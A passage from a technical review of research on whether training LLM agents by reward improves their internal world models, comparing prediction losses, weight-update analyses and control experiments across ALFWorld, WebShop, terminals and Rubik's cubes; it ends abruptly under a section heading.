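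This is the most direct evidence so far against the idea that learning to act automatically improves a model's picture of its environment, but its strength depends on what the measure captures. Xu and colleagues call the measure entropy. In Conant and Ashby's theorem, entropy measured how much outcomes vary, but here it would measure how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If a model gives "hot" a probability of 0.9 and "cold" 0.1 as the next word about an apple, the entropy is 0.33 whichever word is right, because it depends only on the model's own probabilities. Accuracy would require the cross-entropy, − log p(actual word), which is 0.11 if the apple is hot and 2.30 if it is cold.

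The paper describes the measure as the entropy of the model's distribution "over the ground-truth next-state tokens", which could mean either entropy in the strict sense or cross-entropy. If it is strict entropy, reward-only training made the model less certain, but not necessarily more often wrong, and a model that was confident in false predictions would score well. Xu and colleagues treat lower values as better prediction, which is a natural reading if the measure is cross-entropy.

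The test also required the models to write the next observation immediately, without reasoning, so that models trained in different ways would face the same conditions. However, the reward-only model had learned over 300 rounds of training to reason before every action. If this made it likely to start every reply with reasoning, it would assign lower probabilities to the first words of an observation, even if its internal picture of the kitchen was no worse than before. The prediction-trained models had also learned to reason first, but they had practised describing observations. Some of the difference between the models may therefore come from writing habits.

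This measure covers both the wording and the contents of an observation. When an agent walks to a desk, the game lists everything on it, perhaps a credit card and a keychain. Those items don't help an agent find an apple, so training that rewards only finding apples doesn't encourage it to keep predicting them. Even if it stops doing so, it might still know that opening a microwave makes its contents visible.

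*Reward, or the Observation Stream?* describes similar selectiveness in a much simpler agent that maintains a simulated jet engine. Dirt builds up on the engine and hides the slower wear underneath, and maintenance removes the dirt. After reward training, the agent's internal representation tracked the dirt, which the agent had to react to, and discarded the wear. After training on sensor data without rewards, it tracked the wear and discarded the dirt. Average prediction error would be a poor summary of this difference.

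A better test for the household agents would let each model reason before predicting the next observation, then have people judge whether the prediction includes what matters for the task. Yu and colleagues ran this test before and after prediction training. Neither paper reports it for the model trained only on reward, so the loss of explicit world-model accuracy may be smaller than it appears, or limited to details the agent doesn't need.

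Results from computer terminals suggest that reward training doesn't always make prediction worse. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies a training loss that combines reward and prediction, but it also includes agents trained by reward alone. With reward alone, Qwen3-8B went from solving 34% of held-out tasks to 55%, while its cross-entropy on terminal output, a clear measure of prediction, barely changed. The researchers measured cross-entropy on 2,168 trajectories produced by a stronger model, so the agent couldn't score well just by knowing its own habits.

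Imitation can also make prediction worse. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuning on an expert's commands alone made a model worse at predicting most of the terminal's output. The paper also compares the direction of training updates that would improve the model's commands with the direction that would improve its predictions. The two were similar at the start, with a cosine of 0.83, but within 10 to 20 training steps the cosine had fallen to the level of noise. Perhaps the first few steps teach something that helps with both, such as the format of terminal sessions. If so, a researcher who tested a model after very little training might find a joint gain that later training would undo.

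Training on actions alone did not make a language model better at prediction in any of these three experiments, even though task success in ALFWorld more than quadrupled. This is hard to reconcile with a shared mechanism. If one transition function produced both the actions and the predictions, training that improved the actions this much should also have improved at least some predictions. The model may have learned the transition function in pre-training and only learned to use it here, but in that case the training did not improve its world model.

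### Fewer places searched

Reward-only training narrowed the agent's behaviour. Xu and colleagues counted the different observations and effective actions each model produced per task, in episodes of up to 30 turns.

| Training | Effective actions | Observations | Turns | Observations over three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 14.8 | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| Prediction training | 7.8 | 13.5 | 24.9 | 26.5 |
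| Reward-only training | 7.1 | 8.1 | 12.6 | 10.3 |
| Prediction, then reward | 8.4 | 9.7 | 12.4 | 13.9 |

An agent that finishes quickly sees less of the kitchen, so the drop from 14.8 observations to 8.1 isn't a fault in itself. The last column is more informative. In three attempts at the same task, the reward-only agent saw only about two more observations than in one, so it seems to have taken almost the same route each time. The two-stage agent used the same number of turns but saw about four more, and also saw more per turn.

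In *Internalizing World Models via Self-Play Finetuning for Agentic RL*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in environments unlike anything in a model's pre-training data. As reward training went on, pass@1 rose slightly while pass@k dropped markedly, so the agent became more reliable on a narrower range of tasks. Pass@k did not drop this way in environments that resembled the pre-training data.

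The narrower routes might explain the loss of predictive accuracy. The held-out transitions came from episodes in which the untrained model wandered, and an agent that goes straight to the microwave gets little practice with the situations in them. The narrower routes might also explain why practising prediction helped most on unfamiliar tasks, since an agent that searches a few more places is more likely to find the knife. The two-stage agent's advantage could then owe more to its search habits than to the accuracy of its predictions. The counts can't separate these explanations, because knowing better where to look might also lead the agent to visit more places.

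Xu and colleagues also argue that the two-stage model can't just be a refined version of the reward-only model, because both the reward-only model and the prediction-trained model solved some tasks that the two-stage model failed. But agents that choose their words with some randomness don't solve the same tasks every time, so two attempts by a single model would also differ. The researchers would need to compare such attempts to show that the difference between models is larger than chance.

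### What a training update reads and writes

Xu and colleagues compared how the two kinds of training changed the model's weights, because behaviour alone did not show whether both had changed the same parts of the model. A language model consists largely of tables of numbers called weight matrices. Each matrix turns a list of activations into another list for the next step of the calculation. Training changes the numbers, and the update is the new matrix minus the old one.

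An update can look like a hopeless jumble of millions of small changes, but mathematicians can split any table into a sum of simple parts. Each part responds to one pattern in the incoming list and adds one pattern to the outgoing list. The pattern it responds to is its input direction, and the pattern it adds is its output direction. One part might respond to signs that the microwave is closed and make the command "open microwave" more likely. Another might respond to the same signs and make the model expect the sentence "The microwave is closed." These two would read the same input and write different outputs. (The example is only an illustration, since Xu and colleagues did not work out what their directions mean.)

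In symbols, the update Δ is

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

This is the singular value decomposition. Each v is an input direction, each u is an output direction, and each σ is the strength of that part. When a list of activations x arrives, the update changes the result by

Δx = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

where v₁ · x measures how much of the pattern v₁ is present in x. Suppose x is (3, 4), and two updates each have a single part with the input direction (0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 1. Both compute 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If one has the output direction (1, 0), it adds (5, 0) to the result. If the other has (0, 1), it adds (0, 5). Their inputs are identical, but their outputs are orthogonal, or at right angles, so neither interferes with what the other writes.

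Xu and colleagues argue that prediction training and reward training have roughly this relationship. To test it, they took the 500 strongest output directions of the prediction update. They rebuilt the agent with only the part of the reward update that writes in those directions, or with only the rest, and measured task success. They did the same with the 500 strongest input directions. The table gives the average success rates.

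| Part of the reward update kept | Reward training after prediction | Reward training from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 84.4% | 78.3% |
| Only the prediction update's output directions | 58.6% | 51.7% |
| Everything except those output directions | 88.3% | 81.2% |
| Only the prediction update's input directions | 81.6% | 72.3% |
| Everything except those input directions | 83.6% | 66.0% |

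The contrast is clearest in the middle column. Restricting the reward update to the prediction update's input directions left the success rate at 81.6%, almost as high as before, while restricting it to 500 random input directions cut it to 41.1%. Restricting the reward update to the prediction update's output directions cut success to 58.6%, not far above the 49.9% for random output directions. The reward update therefore relies on many of the same input directions as the prediction update, but mostly affects different output directions.

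Removing directions is less informative for the same update. Removing the prediction update's output directions did not reduce the agent's success, and removing its input directions reduced it very little. The reward update evidently has enough spare capacity to work from either set of inputs. When reward training started from the original model, however, removing the shared inputs reduced success to 66.0%. Xu and colleagues infer that a model trained on prediction learns alternative ways to interpret the situation, which makes it more robust.

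In the last column, the agent that kept just one random input direction of this reward update still completed 30.2% of tasks, close to the prediction-trained model's 32.7% and well above the original model's 17.7%. The researchers seem to have added the prediction update to the rebuilt agents here too, as their description of the method suggests. If so, 78.3% is not quite the right baseline, and some altered agents beating it needn't mean much.

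### Two overlaps that compare reward with reward

Xu and colleagues also measured directly how closely two updates align. For the single strongest direction in each update, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal. Across the model's 196 weight matrices, the overlap averaged 0.63 for inputs and 0.04 for outputs, equivalent to angles of roughly 37 and 78 degrees.

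These are the overlaps between two reward-training updates, one to the original model and one to the model that had already practised prediction. They show that reward training read similar inputs in both cases but wrote to different outputs.

Both updates come from training on the same household tasks with the same reward, yet their strongest output directions are nearly orthogonal. This weakens the case that different outputs reflect different abilities, because near-orthogonality alone can't show that one update is about predicting and another about acting. It may be common between any two training runs, since a weight matrix's output space has thousands of dimensions and two random directions in it are almost always nearly orthogonal. The main evidence about prediction and reward is still the projection tests.

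The contrast between inputs and outputs also shrinks when the comparison includes more than one direction. With the 250 strongest directions, the overlap is 0.39 for inputs and 0.24 for outputs. Larger sets overlap more by chance, which probably explains some of the rise for outputs but not the fall for inputs.

On τ²-Bench, with Qwen3-8B, the same overlaps between reward updates were 0.81 for inputs and 0.04 for outputs. The projection tests were much less clear. Training on prediction and then reward raised success only from 33.7% to 45.0%, and every version of the reward update from the original model scored between 34.0% and 40.7%, whichever directions the researchers kept. Each result had an error of up to four points, so differences within this small range would have been hard to detect. Xu and colleagues accept that the weight pattern replicated better than its effect on behaviour.

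### Combining two separately trained models

If prediction training and reward training write to different outputs, one might be able to train two models separately and add their updates together. Xu and colleagues tried this with TIES, which keeps the largest 40% of the changes in each update, drops those that conflict with the dominant sign, and averages the rest. They also tried KnOTS, a refinement that first rewrites both updates in terms of a common set of directions. These are normally output directions, but the researchers also tested a version with common input directions, because the updates seemed to share inputs.

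| ALFWorld agent | Average success |
|---|---|
| Reward-only model | 78.3% |
| Merged with prediction model, TIES | 78.8% |
| Merged with prediction model, common outputs | 81.2% |
| Merged with prediction model, common inputs | 83.2% |
| Prediction, then reward | 84.4% |

Without any further training, the best merged model came within about a point of the model that had gone through both stages. So reward training can benefit from the results of prediction training without building on them, as one might expect if the two produce separate but compatible abilities. But the advantage of common inputs over common outputs is only two points, and each figure has a spread of nearly two points.

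Merging the prediction-trained model into the two-stage model raised success to as much as 86.3%. This is weak evidence that the prediction training itself helped, because several cruder changes to the two-stage model did as well or better. One of them, deleting the reward update's 25 strongest shared input directions, raised success to 88.9%. The unaltered model may just have been trained slightly past the point where it performed best.

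Merging worked less well in customer service. Merging the prediction-trained and reward-only models gave success rates of 38.0% or 40.7%, depending on the version, compared with 39.3% for reward-only training and 45.0% for two-stage training. Adding the prediction update to the two-stage model a second time reduced its success rate to below 40%. Xu and colleagues present merging as a way to preserve the world model, but they report only task success for the merged models. Testing how well those models predict would show whether merging preserves the world model.

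### Whether shared inputs mean a shared mechanism

One would expect shared inputs if both abilities depend on the same picture of the kitchen. A model needs to know that the microwave is closed both to predict what opening it will do and to decide whether to open it. A single internal representation of that fact could serve both purposes. The mechanism would then be partly shared, with the model reading the state of the environment once and using it in two ways.

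However, some overlap in inputs would probably arise whatever the model was learning. For a single token, the standard calculation of how to change a weight matrix gives

change ∝ (error signal) × (incoming activations)ᵀ

The input directions of an update come largely from the model's activations during training, and the output directions come from the errors it has to correct. Both kinds of training use descriptions of the same kitchens, so they produce similar activations. Their errors differ because one kind of training concerns observations and the other concerns commands. Two unrelated skills learned from the same text could therefore produce much the same pattern of similar input directions and different output directions.

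The format-only model from Yu and colleagues' experiment would make a good control because it processed the same kitchen text but learned almost nothing useful about acting. If the reward update shared as many input directions with the format-only update as with the prediction update, the overlap would come from the text. If it shared far fewer with the format-only update, the directions it shared with the prediction update would be more likely to reflect knowledge of the environment.

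Xu and colleagues call the link between the weights and the agents' behaviour plausible but observational, and say the origin of the pattern is still unknown. It could partly reflect the different kinds of text that the two stages train the model to write. They studied two text-only benchmarks and two models from the same family, and applied each change to every part of the network at once. They leave stronger causal tests, including edits to activations, for future work.

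Such a test on the household agent could repeat the closed-microwave edit from the discussion of probes, but along an input direction that both updates share, and ask for a prediction as well as an action. If the agent predicted that heating would work and also skipped the command to open the door, its prediction and action would depend on the same information. If only one of them changed, the two kinds of training would have used the same activations for different purposes.

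## Adding prediction to agent training

If one transition function guides both prediction and action, improving an agent's predictions should improve its actions. The household experiments gave this some support. Agents that practised prediction before reward training completed more tasks than agents trained on reward alone, and *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* found the same in customer service. Other researchers have tried the idea on Rubik's Cubes, where they can check a model's internal picture square by square, and on household and terminal agents that practise prediction during reward training. The practice usually helped these models act, but it is harder to show that it did so by improving their picture of the environment.

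### Solving a cube without watching it

In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to solve Rubik's Cubes. A model reads the colour of every square on a scrambled cube and then writes a list of moves. Unlike an ALFWorld agent, which can go back and look at the microwave, the model is not shown the cube again, so it has to keep track of the colours itself. An accurate world model ought therefore to matter a great deal here.

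The researchers used the ordinary cube, with 54 squares, and a smaller one with 24. They compared three ways of training:

- Move training teaches the model to write the shortest solution, one move at a time.
- State pretraining gives the model random moves and trains it to name the colour of every square after each one. Move training follows.
- Joint training uses the same shortest solutions as move training, but the model also has to name the colours along the way.

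For a cube with P squares, the state loss after a given move is

L_state = −(1/P) Σ log p(correct colour of square i)

and joint training simply adds this to the loss for predicting moves.

The researchers then trained a linear probe for each square to predict its colour in the hidden cube from the model's activations. Both kinds of state training made the probes more accurate. A later experiment varied the amount of state pretraining. Without any, the probes identified 39% of colours for the smaller cube and 56% for the larger one. After five passes over an eighth of the available examples, the figure for the smaller cube rose to 75%. Guessing among six colours would give about 17%, but the probes have an easier task because the model's input includes the starting colours, and one turn moves only 12 of the smaller cube's 24 squares and 20 of the larger one's 54.

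Edits to the activations also worked more often in models with state training. The researchers swapped a model's encoded cube for another that was equally far from solved but needed a different next move. They counted the edit as successful if the model's next move suited the new cube. The state-trained models therefore seem to rely more on their encoded cube when choosing a move.

However, the comparison's design favours state training. During that training, the model's activations feed directly into linear classifiers, so it learns to store the colours in a form that linear probes can read and edit. A model trained only on moves may store them in another form, just as the Othello models stored pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of by colour. The difference in probe accuracy may therefore exaggerate the difference in how much information the models hold about the colours.

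Success at solving cubes doesn't depend on probes. A solution counted if it used at most three more moves than necessary. These results are for the larger cube, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Half the examples | All the examples | Half the examples, then GRPO on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| State pretraining, then moves | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Joint | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

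Joint training used the same cubes and solutions as move training, so extra examples can't explain its advantage. Naming the colours must have taught the model something that improved its moves.

Most of that advantage was there before any reward training. GRPO, which rewarded the model only for solving the cube, added 2.2 points after move training, 4.4 after state pretraining and 3.9 after joint training. Relative to each model's starting score, these are gains of 15%, 19% and 15%. A better picture of the cube let the model start reward training from a higher score, but didn't clearly increase its proportional gain.

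Joint training did less well on the smaller cube by a stricter measure, the share of cubes solved in the fewest possible moves. After GRPO, this share was 8.0% for move training, 10.4% for joint training and 18.8% for state pretraining.

### Probe accuracy and later gains

Gupta and colleagues also asked whether probe accuracy predicts how much a model will gain from GRPO. They trained 41 models for each cube, varying only the amount of state pretraining and keeping move training and GRPO short. The table sorts the models into six groups by probe accuracy and gives each group's average gain from GRPO in percentage points.

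| Probe accuracy | Gain, smaller cube | Gain, larger cube |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Second | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Third | 17.5 | 4.9 |
| Fourth | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| Fifth | 22.3 | 5.7 |
| Highest | 23.9 | 6.0 |

The correlation between probe accuracy and gain was 0.80 for the smaller cube and 0.35 for the larger one. Without the seven models in the lowest group, the correlations rose to 0.94 and 0.84. The researchers justify the exclusion by saying that these models behave atypically. On the smaller cube, the models solved almost nothing, so GRPO had no successes to reinforce. On the larger cube, they started so low that they had more room to improve. Both explanations are plausible, but they are opposite, and the researchers seem to have arrived at them after seeing the results.

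For the larger cube, the effect is small despite the correlation of 0.84, since the remaining groups differ by only 1.3 points. GRPO raised accuracy from 12.1% to 18.5% without state pretraining and from 38.3% to 44.4% with the most state pretraining, a slightly smaller gain. (These figures cover only cubes at most 11 moves from solved, so they are higher than those in the earlier table.) The effect is much larger for the smaller cube. The model without state pretraining solved about one cube in 10,000 both before and after GRPO, while the model with the most state pretraining improved from 12.9% to 37.7%.

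Starting accuracy could explain much of this. Models with more state pretraining solved more cubes before GRPO, which gave GRPO more successes to learn from. On the larger cube, probe accuracy correlated at 0.96 with solving accuracy before GRPO, so the experiment can hardly separate their effects. Comparing models that start with equal solving accuracy but differ in probe accuracy would be more informative.

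To test whether models with more state pretraining did better only because they had trained for longer, another experiment split a fixed set of examples between state pretraining and move training. With long training, accuracy was highest when about an eighth of the set went to state pretraining, and a larger share left too few examples for learning solutions. With shorter training, the best share was larger. So some practice at tracking the cube raised accuracy more than the same amount of practice at solving it. In the best such model for the smaller cube, GRPO then helped most with hard cases. Accuracy rose from 15.8% to 63.8% for cubes nine moves from solved, but fell from 97.4% to 94.7% for those five moves away.

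These experiments don't rule out the possibility that any detailed exercise on cubes would have helped the network somewhat, because none of them included a model pretrained on the wrong colours. The models also began with random weights, whereas Qwen had already been pretrained on text about kitchens before its training in ALFWorld.

### A prediction loss on the agent's own attempts

No program supplies a household agent with the full hidden state of a web shop or a terminal. But every attempt already records what the agent observed after each action. Lu and colleagues use these observations in a method called PaW, which adds a prediction loss to reinforcement learning:

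L = L_RL + λ L_WM

L_RL is the usual loss for the agent's actions, L_WM is the loss for predicting the next observation, and λ sets the balance between them. Both losses train the same network on the same attempts. Because a language model reads from left to right, an observation that comes after an action can't affect that action's probability. The method adds about 2% to the training time, and the finished agent generates actions the same way it would without it.

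The weight λ depends on how well the agent is doing at a task:

λ = 1 − (average reward / maximum reward)

If the agent succeeds at the apple task in two of eight attempts, λ is 0.75, ignoring small penalties for invalid commands. If it fails every time, λ is 1. GRPO then has almost nothing to learn from, but the failed attempts still show what happens when an agent opens a fridge. PaW also skips the quarter of transitions in which the agent was most certain about its action, on the assumption that they are repetitive.

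The usual loss for predicting text is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Lu and colleagues replace it with 1 − p, the mean absolute error, because observations contain many details that nobody could predict, such as product codes in a web shop. The two losses push on the model with different strengths:

cross-entropy: 1 − p

mean absolute error: p(1 − p)

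These are the sizes of the gradient with respect to the model's output score for the correct token. PaW also drops any token whose probability is above 0.2.

| Probability of the correct token | Push from cross-entropy | Push from PaW's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

Cross-entropy loss produces the largest gradients on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. Lu and colleagues examined 1,000 of these tokens in WebShop and found that 81% were surface details such as product codes, while only 0.2% mattered for the task. PaW's loss gives almost no weight to the lowest-probability tokens and concentrates on those with low but not negligible probabilities.

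Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 68.5% of ALFWorld tasks when trained with a cross-entropy prediction loss, slightly fewer than the 70.0% it completed with no prediction loss. Cross-entropy affects training much more strongly than PaW's loss at the same λ, so a smaller λ might have avoided the drop.

### Shuffled observations and random tokens

Lu and colleagues tested whether the predictions had to be correct by corrupting them in two ways. In one version, they shuffled the observations, so that each action came with the result of a different action. In the other, they replaced the observations with random tokens. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over three runs where the researchers report an average.

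| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| With PaW | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| With PaW, shuffled observations | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| With PaW, random tokens | 69.8% | 60.8% |
| With PaW, λ always 1 | 75.5% | 67.0% |
| With cross-entropy instead | 68.5% | 57.2% |

Shuffling preserved only 2.2 of PaW's 7.9-point gain in ALFWorld and 0.6 of its 8.0-point gain in WebShop. Even the 2.2 may be chance, because individual runs of reward-only training varied by about four points. The shuffled version contains the same sentences about fridges and countertops as the correct one, so it should have preserved most of the gain if PaW worked by making the model more familiar with that language. This is good evidence that the pairing of actions with their results matters, and better evidence than the cube experiments offer.

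The random tokens were meant to test whether any dense training signal would help, but they are a weak test because PaW's loss is designed to give unlikely tokens little weight. A random token from a vocabulary of many thousands usually has a probability close to zero, which makes its training signal, p(1 − p), close to zero too. The model therefore received almost no extra training, and a success rate of 69.8% would be expected whatever the reason for PaW's success. The shuffled version may have the same problem to a lesser extent, since the model often gives the wrong observation a low probability.

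Shuffling can also disrupt more than the link between an action and its effect. An observation from another kitchen doesn't fit the history either, so the model can't learn to keep track of the room it is in. A more precise control would pair each action with the result of a different action in the same situation, such as pairing "heat the apple" with the result of opening the microwave. Lu and colleagues already generate such results for a test of prediction, so they could use them in training too.

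The gains were smaller where reward training already worked well. With Qwen2.5-7B, PaW raised ALFWorld success from 77.6% to 80.6%, well within the variation between runs. Llama 3.2-3B almost never succeeded in WebShop when trained on reward alone and finished at 4.0%, but it reached 62.2% with PaW. Reward training needs occasional successes to learn from, and practising prediction seems to have changed the model enough to produce some. The researchers did not try shuffled observations with this model, so it is unclear whether it needed accurate predictions or only some change that moved it away from its unsuccessful behaviour.

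A test across environments suggests that only part of the benefit comes from knowledge of the training environment. The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in ALFWorld and then tested it in WebShop, where knowledge of household objects is no help. The model completed 5.7% of the shopping tasks when trained with reward alone and 10.8% when trained with PaW. Its average scores, which give partial credit, were 13.2 and 44.8 respectively, compared with 23.1 for the untrained model. Lu and colleagues suggest that knowledge of transitions carries over between domains. Another possibility is that reward training in one environment damages general skills, such as reading a page and picking a sensible action from a list, and that the prediction loss helps to preserve them.

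### Predicting what a terminal will print

A model can learn more from a terminal than from a text-game kitchen. The terminal prints file listings, error messages and test results, and even a failed attempt may contain thousands of words of this output. Shrivastava and colleagues' method, ECHO, adds cross-entropy on that text to GRPO, with λ fixed at 0.05.

The prediction weight needs to be small. In tests of values from 0.001 to 0.2, prediction began to interfere with acting at 0.1, and at 0.2 some agents collapsed into attempts whose output was easy to predict but of no use. A low prediction loss can therefore mean either that an agent knows terminals well or that it only runs commands with predictable output.

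The researchers tested the agents on TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks, with five attempts at each. One of their starting models had learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations.

| Starting model | Before reward training | Reward only | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.57% | 2.70% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-8B with expert demonstrations | 5.62% | 7.64% | 7.87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.27% | 5.17% | 10.79% |

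Shrivastava and colleagues describe ECHO as doubling the success rate, which is about right for two of the three models. The third gained one success. Qwen3-8B went from 12 to 23 successes in 445 attempts, but each success rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the 2.5-point difference could easily be chance. Qwen3-14B's increase from 23 to 48 successes is more convincing.

On 100 new tasks of the kind used in training, the gains were larger and more consistent. Qwen3-8B scored 54.9% with reward alone and 63.7% with ECHO, about the same as with expert demonstrations followed by reward training (63.5%). The researchers infer that demonstrations partly teach a model how terminals respond, and that it can learn this from its own attempts instead. On TerminalBench-2.0, however, ECHO closed only half of the gap between reward training with and without demonstrations. The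 researchers suggest that these harder tasks also require strategy, such as knowing what to try first and when to stop.

ECHO clearly improved prediction of terminal output, whereas reward-only training had left the loss almost unchanged. With ECHO, Qwen3-8B's loss fell from 0.29 to 0.07 on another model's attempts at the familiar kind of task, so the typical probability it gave to the correct token rose from about 75% to 93%. On a set of less familiar tasks, that probability rose from about 63% to 73%.

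The experiment has no counterpart to PaW's shuffled observations, so it can't show that the agents acted better because they predicted better. For Qwen3-8B, part of the gain on TerminalBench-2.0 may have come from speed, because the share of attempts that ran out of time dropped from 19.8% to 9.0%. Speed can't explain the gain for Qwen3-14B, which ran out of time slightly more often with ECHO than without it.

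The researchers also took their best 8-billion-parameter agent and trained it without reward for up to 100 more steps, during which it ran commands and learned only to predict their output. Success rose by 3.8 points on tasks like those in training, by 10.0 on tasks about writing Python scripts and by 5.2 on a mixed set, but fell by 3.9 on a fourth set. For all but the familiar tasks, the researchers had to discard attempts with malformed commands first. They also report the best result from each run, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would at a fixed stopping point. Still, the loss excluded the agent's own commands, so the agent can't have improved by imitating the ones that remained. This is some of the best evidence that learning to predict can change how an agent acts.

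### Unfamiliar puzzles and other things to predict

Prediction training may help most when an environment is unlike anything the model has read about. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, the retitled version of their self-play paper, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Sokoban. Reward training alone raised pass@1 from 16.3% to 25.6% but cut pass@8 from 47.3% to 34.0%. They then had the original model play while describing the current board and predicting the next one, replaced its descriptions with the true boards, and fine-tuned it on the result before reward training. Pass@1 rose to 59.8% and pass@8 to 69.5%. However, this version also gave the model the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets, and reward training with the coordinates but no fine-tuning reached 52.7% and 53.9%. Without the coordinates, fine-tuning before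 reward training raised pass@8 only to 40.6%, still below the untrained model. The descriptions also had to be accurate. Fine-tuning on the model's own uncorrected descriptions led to 39.2% and 44.2%, worse than using the coordinates without fine-tuning. Each figure comes from a single training run.

A comparison by other researchers suggests that predicting observations helps less. In *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with several of these methods and with one of their own, which has the agent forecast its next few actions. ScienceWorld is a text game of school science experiments.

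| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 90.5% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Prediction, then reward | 92.0% | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| ECHO | 94.5% | 71.5% | 67.5% |
| Forecasting its own actions | 95.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |

Practising prediction before reward training made almost no difference here, and ECHO helped by three to seven points. On ScienceWorld, both methods slightly raised the share of tasks completed but lowered the average score, which gives partial credit. The researchers were promoting a rival method and may have tuned it more carefully than the others. Small gains are also hard to interpret because the reward-only agents in this study and the PaW experiments differed by more than any prediction loss improved either one. The agent here completed 90.5% of ALFWorld tasks, whereas the same model trained with the same algorithm completed 77.6% in the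 PaW experiments.

The most successful method in the table never trains the agent to predict an observation. After a successful attempt, the agent learns to write, for each step, the action it took and the two that followed. Forecasting the later actions seems to matter, since learning to write only the current action added two points on ScienceWorld instead of eight. An extra loss can therefore help an agent a lot without directly teaching it about its environment. This isn't quite evidence against world models, because an agent can hardly forecast that it will heat the apple two steps from now without some expectation that the microwave will open. But improvement from an extra loss doesn't by itself show whether the agent needed to know what it would see next.

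### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The cube solvers, PaW and ECHO all support the claim that prediction training helps agents, although the size of the benefit varies a lot. The evidence that agent training teaches prediction is much weaker. In each of these three cases the researchers trained the model to predict, so its better predictions can't show that skill at acting produces a world model.

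Lu and colleagues tested both claims in the same experiment. They gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model 256 new ALFWorld situations and measured its perplexity on the next observation. A model that is always certain and right has a perplexity of 1. They also had the model pick the real observation from eight options. The wrong options were observations that followed other actions in the same situation.

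| Model | Perplexity | Correct choice out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.81 | 28% |
| Reward only | 1.98 | 22% |
| With PaW | 1.38 | 42% |

Reward training made the agent far more successful and somewhat worse at prediction. This agrees with the earlier household experiment and is easier to interpret, because perplexity, unlike strict entropy, depends on what happened. The multiple-choice test doesn't require the model to write an observation, so a habit of reasoning before every reply is less likely to explain the worse predictions. But the drop from 28% to 22% amounts to only about 15 situations, and some of it may be due to chance.

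PaW's success is slight evidence against the idea that agent training teaches prediction. If reward training already taught an agent what its actions do, adding a separate prediction loss would help less.

Chen and colleagues report the main exception. After their Sokoban agent had learned to describe boards, they trained it on reward alone, and the share of next boards it predicted correctly rose from 31.9% to 46.6%. The agent wrote a prediction as part of its reasoning before every action, so reward training could reinforce reasoning that contained good predictions. An ordinary household agent does not write predictions before acting. The researchers measured accuracy on the agent's own games, though, and a better player may reach boards that are easier to predict. A test on a fixed set of boards would be more reliable. Most of the rise came in the first 100 steps of reward training, after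 which accuracy largely levelled off while the agent went on solving more puzzles.

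## Training on wrong predictions and random rewards

Training PaW's agents to predict observations helped them much less when Lu and colleagues paired actions with the wrong observations, which suggests that the agents benefited from learning what their actions do. In September 2026, Che and colleagues ran a similar test on a model that had not been trained with rewards on household tasks, and found that correct observations made surprisingly little difference. After training to predict wrong outcomes, the model predicted less accurately than before but completed three times as many tasks. A model trained with rewards decided by coin flips did nearly as well.

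### Four versions of one model

The study audits the method in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, which rewards a model when its prediction comes close to the real next observation. It compares four versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

- The untrained model is the one its developers released.
- The model with true targets earned a reward when its prediction was similar enough to what the game really returned.
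- The model with wrong targets earned a reward when its prediction was similar enough to a real observation from a different transition.
- The model with coin-flip rewards earned a reward half the time, whatever it predicted.

The three models were trained with the same prompts and settings on the same 20,000 transitions, which the researchers collected using a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. None of them received a reward for completing a task.

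If the action was to heat an apple, the wrong target might be a list of the objects on a shelf, which is real ALFWorld text but has nothing to do with heating. The researchers shuffled the targets at random, so the model could not predict its target from the prompt. Its best strategy was probably to write something that resembled as many observations as possible.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash measured prediction accuracy by judging whether each prediction got the action's effect right. A prediction doesn't have to name a fridge's contents if the agent couldn't have known them, but it counts as wrong if it adds events that didn't happen. For example, if the agent only walks to the fridge, a prediction that the door also opens is wrong.

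Each model then made 64 attempts at each of 274 household tasks, with the list of admissible commands in the prompt.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@64 | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.48% | 56.20% | 45.75% |
| True targets | 37.30% | 83.94% | 57.00% |
| Wrong targets | 34.55% | 83.21% | 27.25% |
| Coin flips | 30.41% | 87.23% | 52.75% |

Training on wrong targets instead of true ones lowered prediction accuracy by almost 30 points but pass@1 by less than three. The difference on pass@64 was two tasks out of 274. If choosing actions depended on the prediction ability that the judge measures, the model trained on wrong targets should have acted worse than the untrained one. The result fits much better with an effect shared by both kinds of training, such as steadier behaviour or a wider search.

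True targets still gave the best pass@1, so correct information may have made the agent a little more reliable. The advantage over wrong targets disappeared once the agents had eight attempts. Coin flips gave the highest pass@64, solving 239 tasks at least once, compared with 230 for true targets.

### A joint gain from coin flips

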